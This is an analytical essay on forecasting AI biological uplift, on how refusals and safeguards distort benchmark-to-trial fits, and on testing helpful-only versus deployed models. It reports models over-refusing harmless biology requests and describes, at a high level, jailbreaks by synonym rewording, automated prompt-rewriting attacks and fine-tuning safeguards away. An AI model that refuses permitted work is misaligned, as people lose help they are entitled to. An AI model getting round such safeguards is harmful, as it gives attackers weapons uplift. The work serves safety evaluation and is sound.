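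The participants' share, $q$, is harder to work out because it is not a compliance rate. A participant who rewords a question after a refusal may lose only a minute and still get all the help. But even if the model answers 90% of requests, a participant could lose most of the uplift if the other 10% concern the one step they can't manage alone.

Real relations are more complicated than this. Guessing keeps multiple-choice scores above zero, and uplift may level off because novices can use only so much advice. Leaving out these complications ensures that any error in the lines below comes only from safeguards.

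### Four ways to pair the measurements

An inability argument depends on how much uplift a new model could give with nothing withheld. Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and, for the deployed models in the fit, half of their ability shows in benchmark scores ($p$ = 0.5) and 80% of it reaches participants ($q$ = 0.8). The new model would score 80 with nothing withheld, so the correct uplift estimate is 40 points.

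The table gives each line's prediction for three versions of the new model: a helpful-only version that scores 80, a deployed version that refuses as much as the older models did and scores 40, and a deployed version that refuses more and scores 20.

| Versions behind the fitted line | Slope | New model helpful-only | New model deployed, same refusals | New model deployed, more refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
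| Helpful-only scores, helpful-only anchors | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Helpful-only scores, deployed anchors | 0.4 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Deployed scores, helpful-only anchors | 1.0 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Deployed scores, deployed anchors | 0.8 | 64 | 32 | 16 |

When the scores and the harm measurements both come from helpful-only models, the slope of the line relating them is correct. A developer can still underestimate harm by applying that line to a deployed model's score, because refusals lower the score and therefore the predicted harm.

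Combining helpful-only scores with deployed anchors gives predictions that are too low in every column. The error is easy to miss because it comes from old studies that somebody else may have run. The developer can correctly remove the new model's safeguards before the benchmark and still predict 32 points instead of 40.

Pairing the older models' deployed scores with helpful-only anchors makes the line too steep, so using the new model's helpful-only score gives a prediction of 80 points, which is a false alarm. Using its deployed score gives exactly the right prediction if the new model refuses as much as the older models did, because its refusals lower the score enough to offset the steeper line. If it refuses more, the prediction drops to 20 points, which is a false all-clear.

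When both measurements use the same deployed model, the slope equals $b$ only if $p$ equals $q$. Refusals will usually lower the score on a benchmark with one attempt per question more than they limit a person who can ask again. In the table, the slope is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Salaudeen and colleagues define concurrent validity as agreement with another validated assessment under exactly the same conditions, and using one deployed model for both measurements doesn't guarantee those conditions.

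A single formula covers every entry. Let $c_n$ be the new model's score with nothing withheld and $p_n$ the share of its ability that reaches the benchmark. The prediction divided by the true uplift is

$$\frac{(bq/p)\,p_n c_n}{b c_n} = \frac{q}{p}\,p_n$$

The prediction is too high when $p_n$ is above $p/q$ and too low when it is below. With deployed models on both sides, the boundary in this example is 0.625, so a new model looks more dangerous than it is if its benchmark score reflects more than 62.5% of its ability, and safer than it is if the score reflects less. Even when $p$ equals $q$ and the slope is right, the formula reduces to $p_n$, so the prediction is still too low if it uses a deployed score for the new model.

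A developer might instead want to predict how much uplift the public will get with the safeguards in place. Helpful-only scores with deployed anchors suit that purpose, provided the new model's safeguards hold back the same share of help as the old ones did. The same restriction applies in medicine. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of models for Covid-19, explains that a model built on treated patients predicts outcomes under the same treatment. A doctor who withholds treatment because the predicted risk is low invalidates the prediction. Likewise, a developer who relaxes the safeguards because of a low forecast from safeguarded models can no longer rely on that forecast.

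### When stronger models get stronger safeguards

If $p$ and $q$ are the same for every older model, as assumed so far, the mismatch only makes the slope wrong, and a developer who learned the ratio $q/p$ could divide it out. The error is worse when safeguards tighten as models improve, because the points no longer lie on a straight line.

This example uses four invented models, again with $b$ = 0.5. The weakest has no effective safeguards, and as the models get stronger, their safeguards let through a smaller share of their ability.

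| Score with nothing withheld | Share let through | True uplift | Uplift measured with safeguards | Score measured with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 36 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 36 |
| 80 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 24 |

Suppose first that the developer has helpful-only scores but the participants used deployed models. Measured uplift rises from 10 to 18 points, stays there, then falls to 12. Between the last two models, ability goes up by a third while the share let through halves, so the measured uplift drops by a third. The best straight line through the four points is

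$$U = 13 + 0.03c$$

where $U$ is the predicted uplift. For a new model with a helpful-only score of 90, the line predicts 15.7 points. The true value is 45, nearly three times as high.

Given this forecast, a developer using Vaccaro and colleagues' scheme with a 25-point threshold would skip the human trial, the only measurement that could have revealed the error.

The correlation between score and uplift in these data is only 0.19. A developer could easily conclude that the benchmark is a poor proxy and stop using it, although it is a perfect one by construction.

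If safeguards affect the benchmark but not the participants, the scores become 20, 36, 36 and 24, while the uplifts are the true ones, from 10 to 40. The correlation is again 0.19. The strongest model scores only four points more than the weakest but gives four times the uplift, and the two middle models have the same score but differ by 10 points of uplift.

The line fitted to these points is roughly $U = 16.5 + 0.29S$, where $S$ is the measured score. For the new model's helpful-only score of 90, the line predicts 43 points, close to the true value of 45. This match is luck, because the same line predicts 22 points for a helpful-only model that scores 20, where the true value is 10. If the new model's safeguards let through a fifth of its ability, its deployed score is 18 and the prediction is 22 points, about half the true value.

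If each model's safeguards reduce both of its measurements by the same share, the points fall exactly on a line with the correct slope of 0.5. Despite the perfect fit, the new model's deployed score of 18 now gives a prediction of 9 points, which is further from the truth than the prediction from either of the poor-looking fits. The line describes the deployed model correctly as long as its safeguards hold back as much from real users as from the benchmark, but an inability argument can't rely on safeguards.

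Statisticians have studied a close parallel in medicine. Doctors often use prognostic models to estimate a patient's risk of some outcome without treatment, so that they can decide whom to treat. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) simulated validating such a model on patients who had received an effective treatment. Fewer patients have the outcome, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If doctors treat high-risk patients more often, the gap in outcome rates between high-risk and low-risk patients also narrows, and the model appears worse at telling them apart. A sound model scores poorly because the treatment worked, much as the perfect benchmark scored poorly in the example above.

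### Why this differs from random error

Every benchmark score and every trial result also contains random error. Random error in the measured uplift scatters the points but does not tilt the line on average. Random error in the scores flattens it by a known factor, which *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* gives as

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of error}}$$

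The true scores in the four-model example have a variance of 500. If each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, $\lambda$ would be 0.83, and in a large sample the slope would fall from 0.5 to about 0.42. Safeguards that multiplied the true scores by factors between 0.3 and 1 flattened the slope to 0.03. Random errors would need a standard deviation of about 89 points to have the same effect, which makes no sense on a test marked out of 100.

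Random error of this kind makes a relation look weaker than it is. A test of whether any relation exists is still valid, though less powerful, according to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*. Researchers can reduce the error by repeating the measurement and averaging the results.

Repeating an evaluation does not correct for a refusal that happens every time. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, a larger study reduces random error, but systematic error would remain in a study of infinite size. A developer could run a virology benchmark a hundred times on a deployed model and get a very precise estimate of $pc$.

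Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, write down a version of this problem for food diaries, whose errors depend partly on how much people really eat. In their notation,

$$W = \psi + \theta X + \varepsilon$$

where $W$ is the recorded amount, $X$ the true amount, $\psi$ a constant shift, $\theta$ a factor that stretches or shrinks the truth, and $\varepsilon$ an error with an average of zero. A benchmark on which every model loses the same share of its ability is the case where $\psi$ is zero and $\theta$ equals $p$. Keogh and White point out that repeated diaries can't reveal $\psi$ or $\theta$, and that errors of this kind can bias a fitted relation in either direction. The four-model example is harder still, since the shrinking factor changes from model to model.

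The standard correction also assumes that the error does not depend on the outcome. Developers can unintentionally violate this assumption if they respond to a high uplift result with stricter safeguards, as such a result helped prompt for Claude Opus 4. Those safeguards can lower the public version's later scores. When this happens, the models with the highest uplift lose the most on the benchmark because their uplift was high.

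In a regression on several benchmarks at once, like the one that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, random error can steepen the estimated relation as well as flatten it. Keogh and White note that with several imprecise measures the bias can go either way. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues demonstrate this with cardiovascular data in *Random measurement error* (2018), where random error led to overestimates as well as underestimates once the analysis included a second related factor. Benchmarks of biological skill overlap heavily, so the same could easily happen with them.

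### Why four or five anchors cannot reveal the error

In the four-model data, uplift rises and then falls, but a developer could not distinguish this bend from noise. All four measured uplifts are within 3.8 points of the flat fitted line. A trial with 75 people in each group and success rates of 20% and 30% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone would produce deviations of this size.

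The low correlation is also weak evidence that the score fails to track uplift. With four points, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.19 runs from about −0.94 to 0.97, so the data would be compatible with almost any relation between score and uplift, including a nearly perfect one.

Larger trials would reduce the noise but wouldn't show how much uplift the safeguards withheld. Each anchor study adds one measured uplift but also one unknown, the share $q$ for that model. The four uplifts in the example fit exactly if $b$ is 0.5 and the shares are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. They fit just as well if $b$ is 1 and every share is half as large. They also fit if safeguards withheld nothing and people got less out of the stronger models. For a new model with a score of 90, the first explanation implies 45 points of uplift, the second implies 90, and the third might imply 15.

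Each additional anchor adds another unknown share along with another measured uplift, so adding anchors isn't enough to determine $p$ or $q$. Someone has to measure one of them separately, which means learning how two versions of the same model differ.

Statistical adjustment can't replace that measurement when the strong models all had safeguards. Pajouheshnia and colleagues tested a method that gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. It worked when doctors' choices depended moderately on risk, but gave wrong results when some high-risk groups contained no untreated patients or when an unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. If every trial of a strong model used the deployed version, there is no strong model without safeguards to give extra weight to. Dropping the safeguarded models would leave only old, weak ones, and the developer would have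 to extrapolate far beyond their scores.

### Do stronger models really refuse more?

The four-model example assumes that safeguards withhold more from stronger models. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. They gave 32 models the same 631 requests to design protein toxins, once each. A language model judged whether each response was a refusal. If it was not, software extracted the longest run of amino-acid letters, checked whether it resembled a natural protein and predicted whether it would be toxic. Their harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose responses passed every stage.

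Nobody made or tested any of the proteins, so "harmful" means that a response passed a computational screen. The screen has some validity, since random sequences with the same lengths and composition as real toxins never passed it. But the harmfulness rate counts refusals as zero, so it is an all-items score.

Across all 32 models, refusal rate and harmfulness rate had almost no correlation (−0.05). However, refusals lower the harmfulness rate, which could hide a tendency for stronger models to refuse more. Five models refused more than 90% of requests, so they scored close to zero regardless of ability. Among the other 27, models that refused more also had higher harmfulness rates, with a correlation of 0.47 and a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.73. Quan and colleagues suggest that more capable models trigger more refusals but produce better sequences when they do answer.

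The audit's published rates allow a rough check on how refusals hide ability. The last column of the table shows the harmfulness rate divided by the share of requests the model answered.

| Model | Refused | Harmfulness rate, all requests | Harmfulness rate, answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 24.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 31.2% | 40.1% |
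| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 50.7% | 54.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.2 look equally capable on the all-items rate, but GPT-5.2 did much better on the requests it answered. Part of that difference could come from which requests it refused. Even so, the results fit the four-model example's assumption that the more able model loses more of its score to refusals.

Quan and colleagues measure ability as the share of requests that produced a sequence between 15 and 1,024 letters long. This share averaged 46.9% for models that refused some requests and 28.1% for models that rarely refused. The measure is crude because a string of suitable length may be biological nonsense. Refusals also lower it, so the true gap in ability is probably larger than the gap between these averages.

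The evidence for a smooth rise is weaker than the overall correlation suggests. Among models that refused fewer than 10% of requests, the correlation fell to 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant. All 17 open-weight models refused less than 6%, and many are small, so the pattern partly reflects a difference between large commercial models and small open ones.

Refusal rates rose and fell across models from the same company. The rate was 0.3% for GPT-4o, 97.5% for GPT-5 and 42.3% for GPT-5.2. It was 98.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.2% for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 100% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

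*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) also found that refusal depends most on which company made the model. It tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in a harmless, a borderline and a more sensitive version. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, although the interval is very wide (5.7 to 78) after accounting for the small number of models. The study didn't measure ability, so we can't tell from it whether stronger models refuse more. One company's safeguards can tighten sharply between releases. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about 33% of the harmless requests, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%.

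A change like that is enough to reverse the direction of the error. Suppose a benchmark uses questions like those harmless requests and counts refusals as wrong, and the refused questions are no harder than the rest. If Opus 4.5 would score 60 without refusals and Opus 4.7 would score 70, their deployed scores would be about 40 and 16. The more capable model would appear to be less than half as skilled as the other.

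Now suppose the developer had fitted a line to older models that refused as often as Opus 4.5, using anchor studies in which participants got all the help the models could give. If $b$ is 0.5, the line's slope is about 0.75 and the true uplift for Opus 4.7 is 35 points. The line would predict an uplift of 52 points from the model's helpful-only score and 12 points from its deployed score.

The assumption that refusals rise steadily therefore looks too simple. A fitted line depends on how safeguards differed among the few models with anchor studies, and with so few models any order is possible. If the shares in the four-model example were 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so that the weakest model had the strictest safeguards, the slope would be 0.63 instead of 0.5. The correlation would be above 0.99, so the developer would seem to have good reason to trust a line that is too steep.

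### If users can get round refusals

The mismatch matters little if refusals are easy to get round. If people reword their questions until they get an answer, $q$ is close to 1, and an anchor study with deployed models measures nearly the same thing as one with helpful-only models.

There is decent evidence that safeguards often fail to block risky requests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that most participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Many models also let openly risky requests through. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 models on BioTIER's high-risk prompts, and Beam, the second strictest, refused only 64.6% of them. Quan and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms raised GPT-5's harmfulness rate from 0.3% on the original 631 requests to 52% on a set of 50 reworded ones.

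If $q$ is close to 1, combining helpful-only scores with deployed anchors is much safer than the four-model example suggests. If the shares that reached participants were 1, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.9, the fitted line would predict about 41 points for a new model that scores 90, when the true value is 45. That error is smaller than the uncertainty in most trials.

For benchmark scores from deployed models, the objection makes the distortion worse. The slope is $bq/p$, and benchmark questions keep their original wording, so $p$ stays low while $q$ rises. The two can differ widely. In GPT-5's results, almost nothing got through with the original wording, but about half did after words were replaced with synonyms. The version of the four-model example in which safeguards affected only the benchmark already assumed that participants got everything, and its correlation was 0.19.

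It is also risky to assume that $q$ is close to 1 because participants met few refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models answering directly with the same models inside scientific agents, which are programs that give a model research tools. GPT-6-Luna refused 46% of harmful requests when asked directly and 8.7% inside an agent called DrugAgent. Yet the share of attempts that obtained harmful help did not rise. It was 2.7% when the model was asked directly and 1.3% inside the agent.

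The result was different for GPT-5.5. Under an automated attack that keeps rewriting the prompt, its refusal rate inside an agent called ChemToolAgent fell from 80% to 6%, and the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 60%. Refusals fell sharply in both cases, but only GPT-5.5 gave more help, so a trial organiser who counted only refusals would miss the difference.

A developer also cannot estimate $q$ from how often the model refuses harmless questions. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found essentially no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Such a model would lose much of its score on a benchmark of ordinary biology questions while still helping some of the people its safeguards are meant to stop.

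## Which variant each measurement should use

The right variant depends on what the developer wants to claim. Developers need helpful-only models in both the benchmark and the anchor study to argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, and deployed models in both to estimate the risk from a product already on sale. Some researchers want developers to test and report both variants whatever the claim. Anchor studies pose the hardest practical problem, because giving dozens of participants a model that never refuses is dangerous.

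### The case for helpful-only models

An inability argument has to hold even if every safeguard fails. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from FAR.AI, lists jailbreaks, fine-tuning services and theft as ways safeguards can fail. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it, and researchers have repeatedly got past the moderation on these services. When the paper appeared, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, so a customer could easily have trained the safeguards away. A hacker or an employee might also steal a model's weights, including those of a helpful-only copy the company made for its own tests.

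An attacker who succeeds in any of these ways gets the ability the safeguards were blocking. Both measurements should therefore use the helpful-only version, because using it for only one gives the fitted line the wrong slope.

The main objection to running a trial with a helpful-only model is that very few attackers will ever have one, so the trial measures help that hardly anyone can get. Someone planning an attack is much more likely to use a public chatbot than to steal weights from a well-guarded company. A developer who acted on the trial's results might block biologists from using a useful product and gain little safety.

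The objection that few people can reach the dangerous version may well be right about how likely an attack is. But it is a control argument, because it relies on safeguards and security, and a developer who makes it needs evidence that both work. The rarity of attacks is also less reassuring for biological weapons than for most crimes, since a single attacker could do enormous harm.

The helpful-only model has to be well made, because careless fine-tuning can make its advice worse or leave some refusals in place. Bowen and colleagues want a version that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the public model on harmless subjects. They acknowledge that developers often train refusals and other skills together, in which case someone has to make this version separately.

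### The case for deployed models

The argument for using deployed models is that AI can only contribute to harm through the help people actually get, and nearly everyone gets that help from a deployed model. A trial with that model also measures behaviour that is hard to predict from a helpful-only test, such as how often people reword a refused question and how soon they give up. If the benchmark and the trial both use the deployed model, the fitted line predicts the product's uplift without a separate estimate of the safeguards' effect.

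However, safeguards change both after a model's launch and between versions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad biology filters, then narrowed them in August 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that, in testing, the update cut the number of biology requests passed to an older model by about 85%. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1.

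Suppose the original filters diverted 40% of the questions on a biology benchmark. An 85% cut would reduce that to 6%, and Fable 5's own score would rise sharply. Anthropic says the August change reduced false alarms and that it checked that the new filter still caught harmful requests. If the filter does still catch them, an attacker would get no more help than before, but a line fitted before the change would now predict more harm. If the new filter also let through some dangerous requests, the real uplift would rise too, and the old line could not show by how much.

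A developer may also change a model's refusals shortly before release. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Participants in a trial of an earlier version would have encountered different refusals than the public did.

Attackers can also get round safeguards, and volunteers are poor stand-ins for the most determined attackers. A student who has agreed to the rules of a study may stop at a refusal that an attacker would spend a week trying to defeat. Organisers can give volunteers known jailbreaks, but not ones that are still undiscovered. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat the result of any test of a safeguarded model as a lower bound on the harm the model could do.

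Developers also deploy more than one variant of a model, particularly in cyber security. OpenAI built a test of requests for high-risk security work, such as chaining several exploits. The standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Customers can use the cyber version only through Daybreak Red, the higher tier of OpenAI's vetted access programme. OpenAI also gave it extra training in exploit development, so it differs from the standard version in skill as well as willingness.

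Knowing a model's access tier is not enough to predict how much it will refuse. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Two months later, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that Astra with the same access had refused every task on another benchmark, RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. The gap between the two models was much smaller on a test of finding weaknesses in websites, at 40.3% to 32%.

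A developer estimating the risk from a product should say which customers the estimate covers. It should test the versions for vetted customers separately, since an attacker could steal an approved account. The results will apply only until the developer changes the filters.

### Testing and reporting both

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test each model with and without its safeguards, because the two results together show what to do next. They describe four possible outcomes.

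| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer online or to release with open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to deploy, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, if the developer protects the weights |
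| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

A developer who tested only the helpful-only version could not tell the first outcome from the second, and might not notice the weak refusals until a more dangerous model had them too. If the developer tested only the deployed version, they could not tell the first outcome from the third, and might publish the weights of a dangerous model.

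The FAR.AI team tried the scheme on four models from 2024. It estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. It then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter judged unsafe. o1 and GPT-4o got 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, and the other three models complied with 10% to 15%.

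What to do about GPT-4o depends on how much accuracy is acceptable. If 60% is too high, OpenAI should have strengthened the model's safeguards before deploying it. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models might be suitable for deployment, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are a warning about later models. Bowen and colleagues offer both thresholds as illustrations. Choosing between them would require an anchor study, because only a study of people can show how much harm corresponds to each score.

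The case study also shows how hard it is for outsiders to carry out the proposal. The team had no helpful-only versions of the commercial models, so it used the deployed models for both halves of the comparison. That works for multiple-choice questions that models rarely refuse, but it would fail on most long or openly dangerous tasks.

Bowen and colleagues argue for testing both versions, because the results should guide what the company does next as well as support a safety case. A safety case needs only one sound argument, either that a helpful-only model can't do serious harm or that the safeguards reliably hold. But weak refusals are worth fixing before a dangerous model has them, and a developer needs to know how dangerous a model is to decide how well to guard its weights.

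The reply is convincing for benchmarks, where a second run takes little extra work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much that run can add. OpenAI gave SecureBio a launch candidate with its external filters off and a "railfree" version, another name for helpful-only. One task was to design genetic sequences that would slip past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The launch candidate refused, which gave no hint of the model's ability. The railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded, usually by finding a known method that would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

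Doubling an anchor study is much more expensive, and the FAR.AI recommendations do not cover trials with people. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for two groups, so a third group of the same size would add nearly $1 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants. Two groups that both have models will also usually differ less than a group with a model and a group without one. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

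OpenAI has nevertheless run a study of this design, though without laboratory work. For its 2024 assessment of GPT-4o, it randomly assigned biology experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat using the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a specially trained research-only version. Because the groups come from the same pool of people and do the same tasks, this design can measure both how much the model helps without safeguards and how much of that help the safeguards remove. A developer that can afford only one large trial would learn more from this design than from two separate trials.

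### Counting the same safeguards twice

A developer can unintentionally make a safety case look stronger than it is by counting the same safeguards twice. Suppose a new model would give people 40 points of uplift without safeguards, and its safeguards, like those of earlier models, let through a quarter of that, so users of the product would gain 10 points. A line fitted to earlier models' helpful-only scores and the uplift measured in trials of their deployed versions would correctly predict those 10 points, because safeguards had already reduced the uplift in those trials. If the developer then discounted the prediction for safeguards again, the estimate would fall to 2.5 points.

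The developer would be wrong to treat the 10 points as the model's unrestricted danger. It would then argue in the safety case that the safeguards stop three quarters of that harm, leaving 2.5 points, a quarter of the true figure.

If $q$ is the share of help that gets through and $U$ is the uplift with nothing withheld, the correct forecast of the product's uplift is $qU$, but the double-counted forecast is $q^2U$. The error is proportionally larger when the safeguards are better. In this example, safeguards that let through a tenth of the help would leave users with 4 points of uplift, but the figure in the safety case would be 0.4.

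Company policies can allow a similar mistake. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches "High" capability to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. Assessing capability first makes sense as long as the model is tested without those safeguards. If safeguards keep uplift low in a trial of the deployed model, OpenAI might rate the model below High. The framework would then not require those safeguards, so OpenAI could loosen them.

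There are two consistent ways to do the calculation. A developer can predict unrestricted uplift from anchors measured on helpful-only models and then subtract the effect of the safeguards once. Or it can use anchors measured on deployed models, which already include that effect, and subtract nothing more.

If the trial used a classifiers-off model, the developer can still credit the classifiers but not the refusal training. But it has to measure how many harmful requests the classifiers block that the model would not refuse, because both layers often catch the same ones. Suppose the model alone refuses 60% of harmful requests and the classifiers alone block 80%. If the two work independently, 8% of requests get through. If the classifiers catch everything the model would have refused, 20% get through, and a developer who assumed independence would understate that share by more than half.

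### Giving participants an unrestricted model

An inability argument depends on what people could do with a helpful-only model, but giving people access to one carries risks that running a benchmark does not. Software can run a benchmark while a few employees look at the answers. In the Active Site trial, 77 people had access to models for eight weeks. If those models had been helpful-only, any participant could have asked for help with something far worse than the assigned task, and the organisers would have had to protect every account and transcript.

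Participants can come across dangerous information even if they have no bad intentions. SecureBio's experts noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its external filters, occasionally included potentially hazardous material in its answers, such as analysis of how viral mutations affect pandemic potential.

Bowen and colleagues discuss a narrower worry, that companies may create security risks by making helpful-only copies outside their usual training process. They think good security and restricted access can manage these risks. That seems reasonable when a handful of employees run tests, but these controls seem much harder to arrange when dozens of students work with the model every week.

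OpenAI took strict precautions when it let outsiders use a railfree model in its GPT-6.2 tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which two leading experts in pandemic science used the model to look for non-public information about existing and new biological threats. They worked in a secure environment, and nobody shared details outside the group. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. The experts judged the model weak at combining known ideas into new threats.

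The exercise with two experts can't anchor a fitted relation. It had no comparison group, and specialists will recognise a promising answer that the attacker they were imitating would miss. A proper trial would mean applying the same security to a hundred or more people.

Helpful-only trials with human participants become harder to justify as models improve. OpenAI gave novices a research-only version of GPT-4o in 2024, when it rated the model's biological risk as low. A helpful-only trial would be most informative for a model close to a dangerous threshold, but the developer would also have the strongest reason not to run it.

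A model with its classifiers turned off is a compromise, and the Active Site trial most likely used several such models. If participants are growing harmless cells, the remaining refusal training should rarely cause refusals. Researchers can then reasonably compare the result with a helpful-only benchmark score, because refusals have not lowered either one much.

The compromise works badly for dangerous subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol's launch candidate refused the DNA screening task even with its classifiers off. It also refused the highest-level planning steps in a protein-design exercise, although it did better than any other model on the parts it attempted. Refusals could also hide much of the uplift in an attack-planning trial run with classifiers off, and pairing that trial with a helpful-only score would bring the mismatch back.

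### What developers and regulators require

Early in 2025, few companies tested both versions. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the published evaluations and found the fullest comparison in OpenAI's system card for o1, which gave results with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but did not specify how often those versions refused or report results for the safeguarded models. Google's dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 all came from safeguarded models. The company noted that refusals had become more frequent, but gave no rate.

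Other companies disclosed less. Meta published one sentence on Llama 3.1 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, saying it had not detected meaningful uplift, and did not specify which version it had tested. In a separate cyber study, Meta said the models ran "without guardrails", although they still refused some requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no detailed results for either version. Outside testers, including METR and the UK institute, mostly worked with safeguarded models through the companies' interfaces.

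The survey covers models several generations old, and practice has changed since. SecureBio's access to the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol shows that at least one company now gives outside testers a helpful-only version. Anthropic used helpful-only versions in its automated biology tests of Claude Opus 5.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI relies partly on a different method, reporting original scores alongside adjusted ones that count refusals as successes. On the test of tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn through lab work, the adjusted score also treats as successes any safe completions that only partly answer the question. OpenAI compares the scores with thresholds based on how well human experts did.

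| Test | Original score | Adjusted score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

The adjusted score is a cautious choice for a safety decision. On ProtocolQA, Astra would have stayed below the threshold even if it had answered every refused question correctly. On the tacit knowledge test, the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach 80%. OpenAI treats the result as above the threshold and puts Astra at the High level for biology and chemistry, while noting that laboratory uplift studies might change that conclusion.

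The same adjustment is a poor way to track progress over time, because a model that refuses more gets a higher score. OpenAI says some of Astra's adjusted scores jumped well above those of earlier models, and attributes this mostly to safety training. A helpful-only run would show how many of the withheld answers Astra knew.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats models and safeguards as separate things to test, and states that the company evaluates both at each stage from training to public release. This is close to what the FAR.AI team asked for, but a company could evaluate both and still compare a helpful-only model's benchmark results with a trial of the deployed model.

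Anthropic's recent work shows why anchor studies should also state which version they used. In an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of experts had 16 hours to work on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz quotes the results, in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold.

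The teams also complained of problems with "specific product surfaces", so at least some of them seem to have used Anthropic's ordinary software. The quoted results do not show whether any filters were on or whether the model could still refuse part of the task, so it is unclear whether to compare the exercise with a helpful-only model's benchmark score or with Mythos's own.

Regulation has moved in the same direction, though less specifically. As Bowen and colleagues quote it, the second draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act would have required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. It also asked for separate tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop these requirements. Article 92 of the Act lets authorities evaluate general-purpose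 models through programming interfaces or other technical means, including access to source code.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required reasonable care to prevent critical harms but did not explicitly require tests of both versions. Bowen and colleagues want the law to go further and give government safety agencies access to helpful-only models. Companies would share results with these agencies in confidence when publishing them would be dangerous. An agency could then check a developer's benchmark scores, but to match them to an anchor study, it would still need a record of which version the participants used.

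### Matching the versions to the claim

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test both a helpful-only version and one with extra training in the dangerous subject, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Training on benchmark-like questions may raise the model's score more than it raises the help people get, so predicting uplift from scores with a line fitted to ordinary helpful-only models may overstate the retrained model's uplift. Ideally, a small, secure trial would measure the retrained model's uplift directly.

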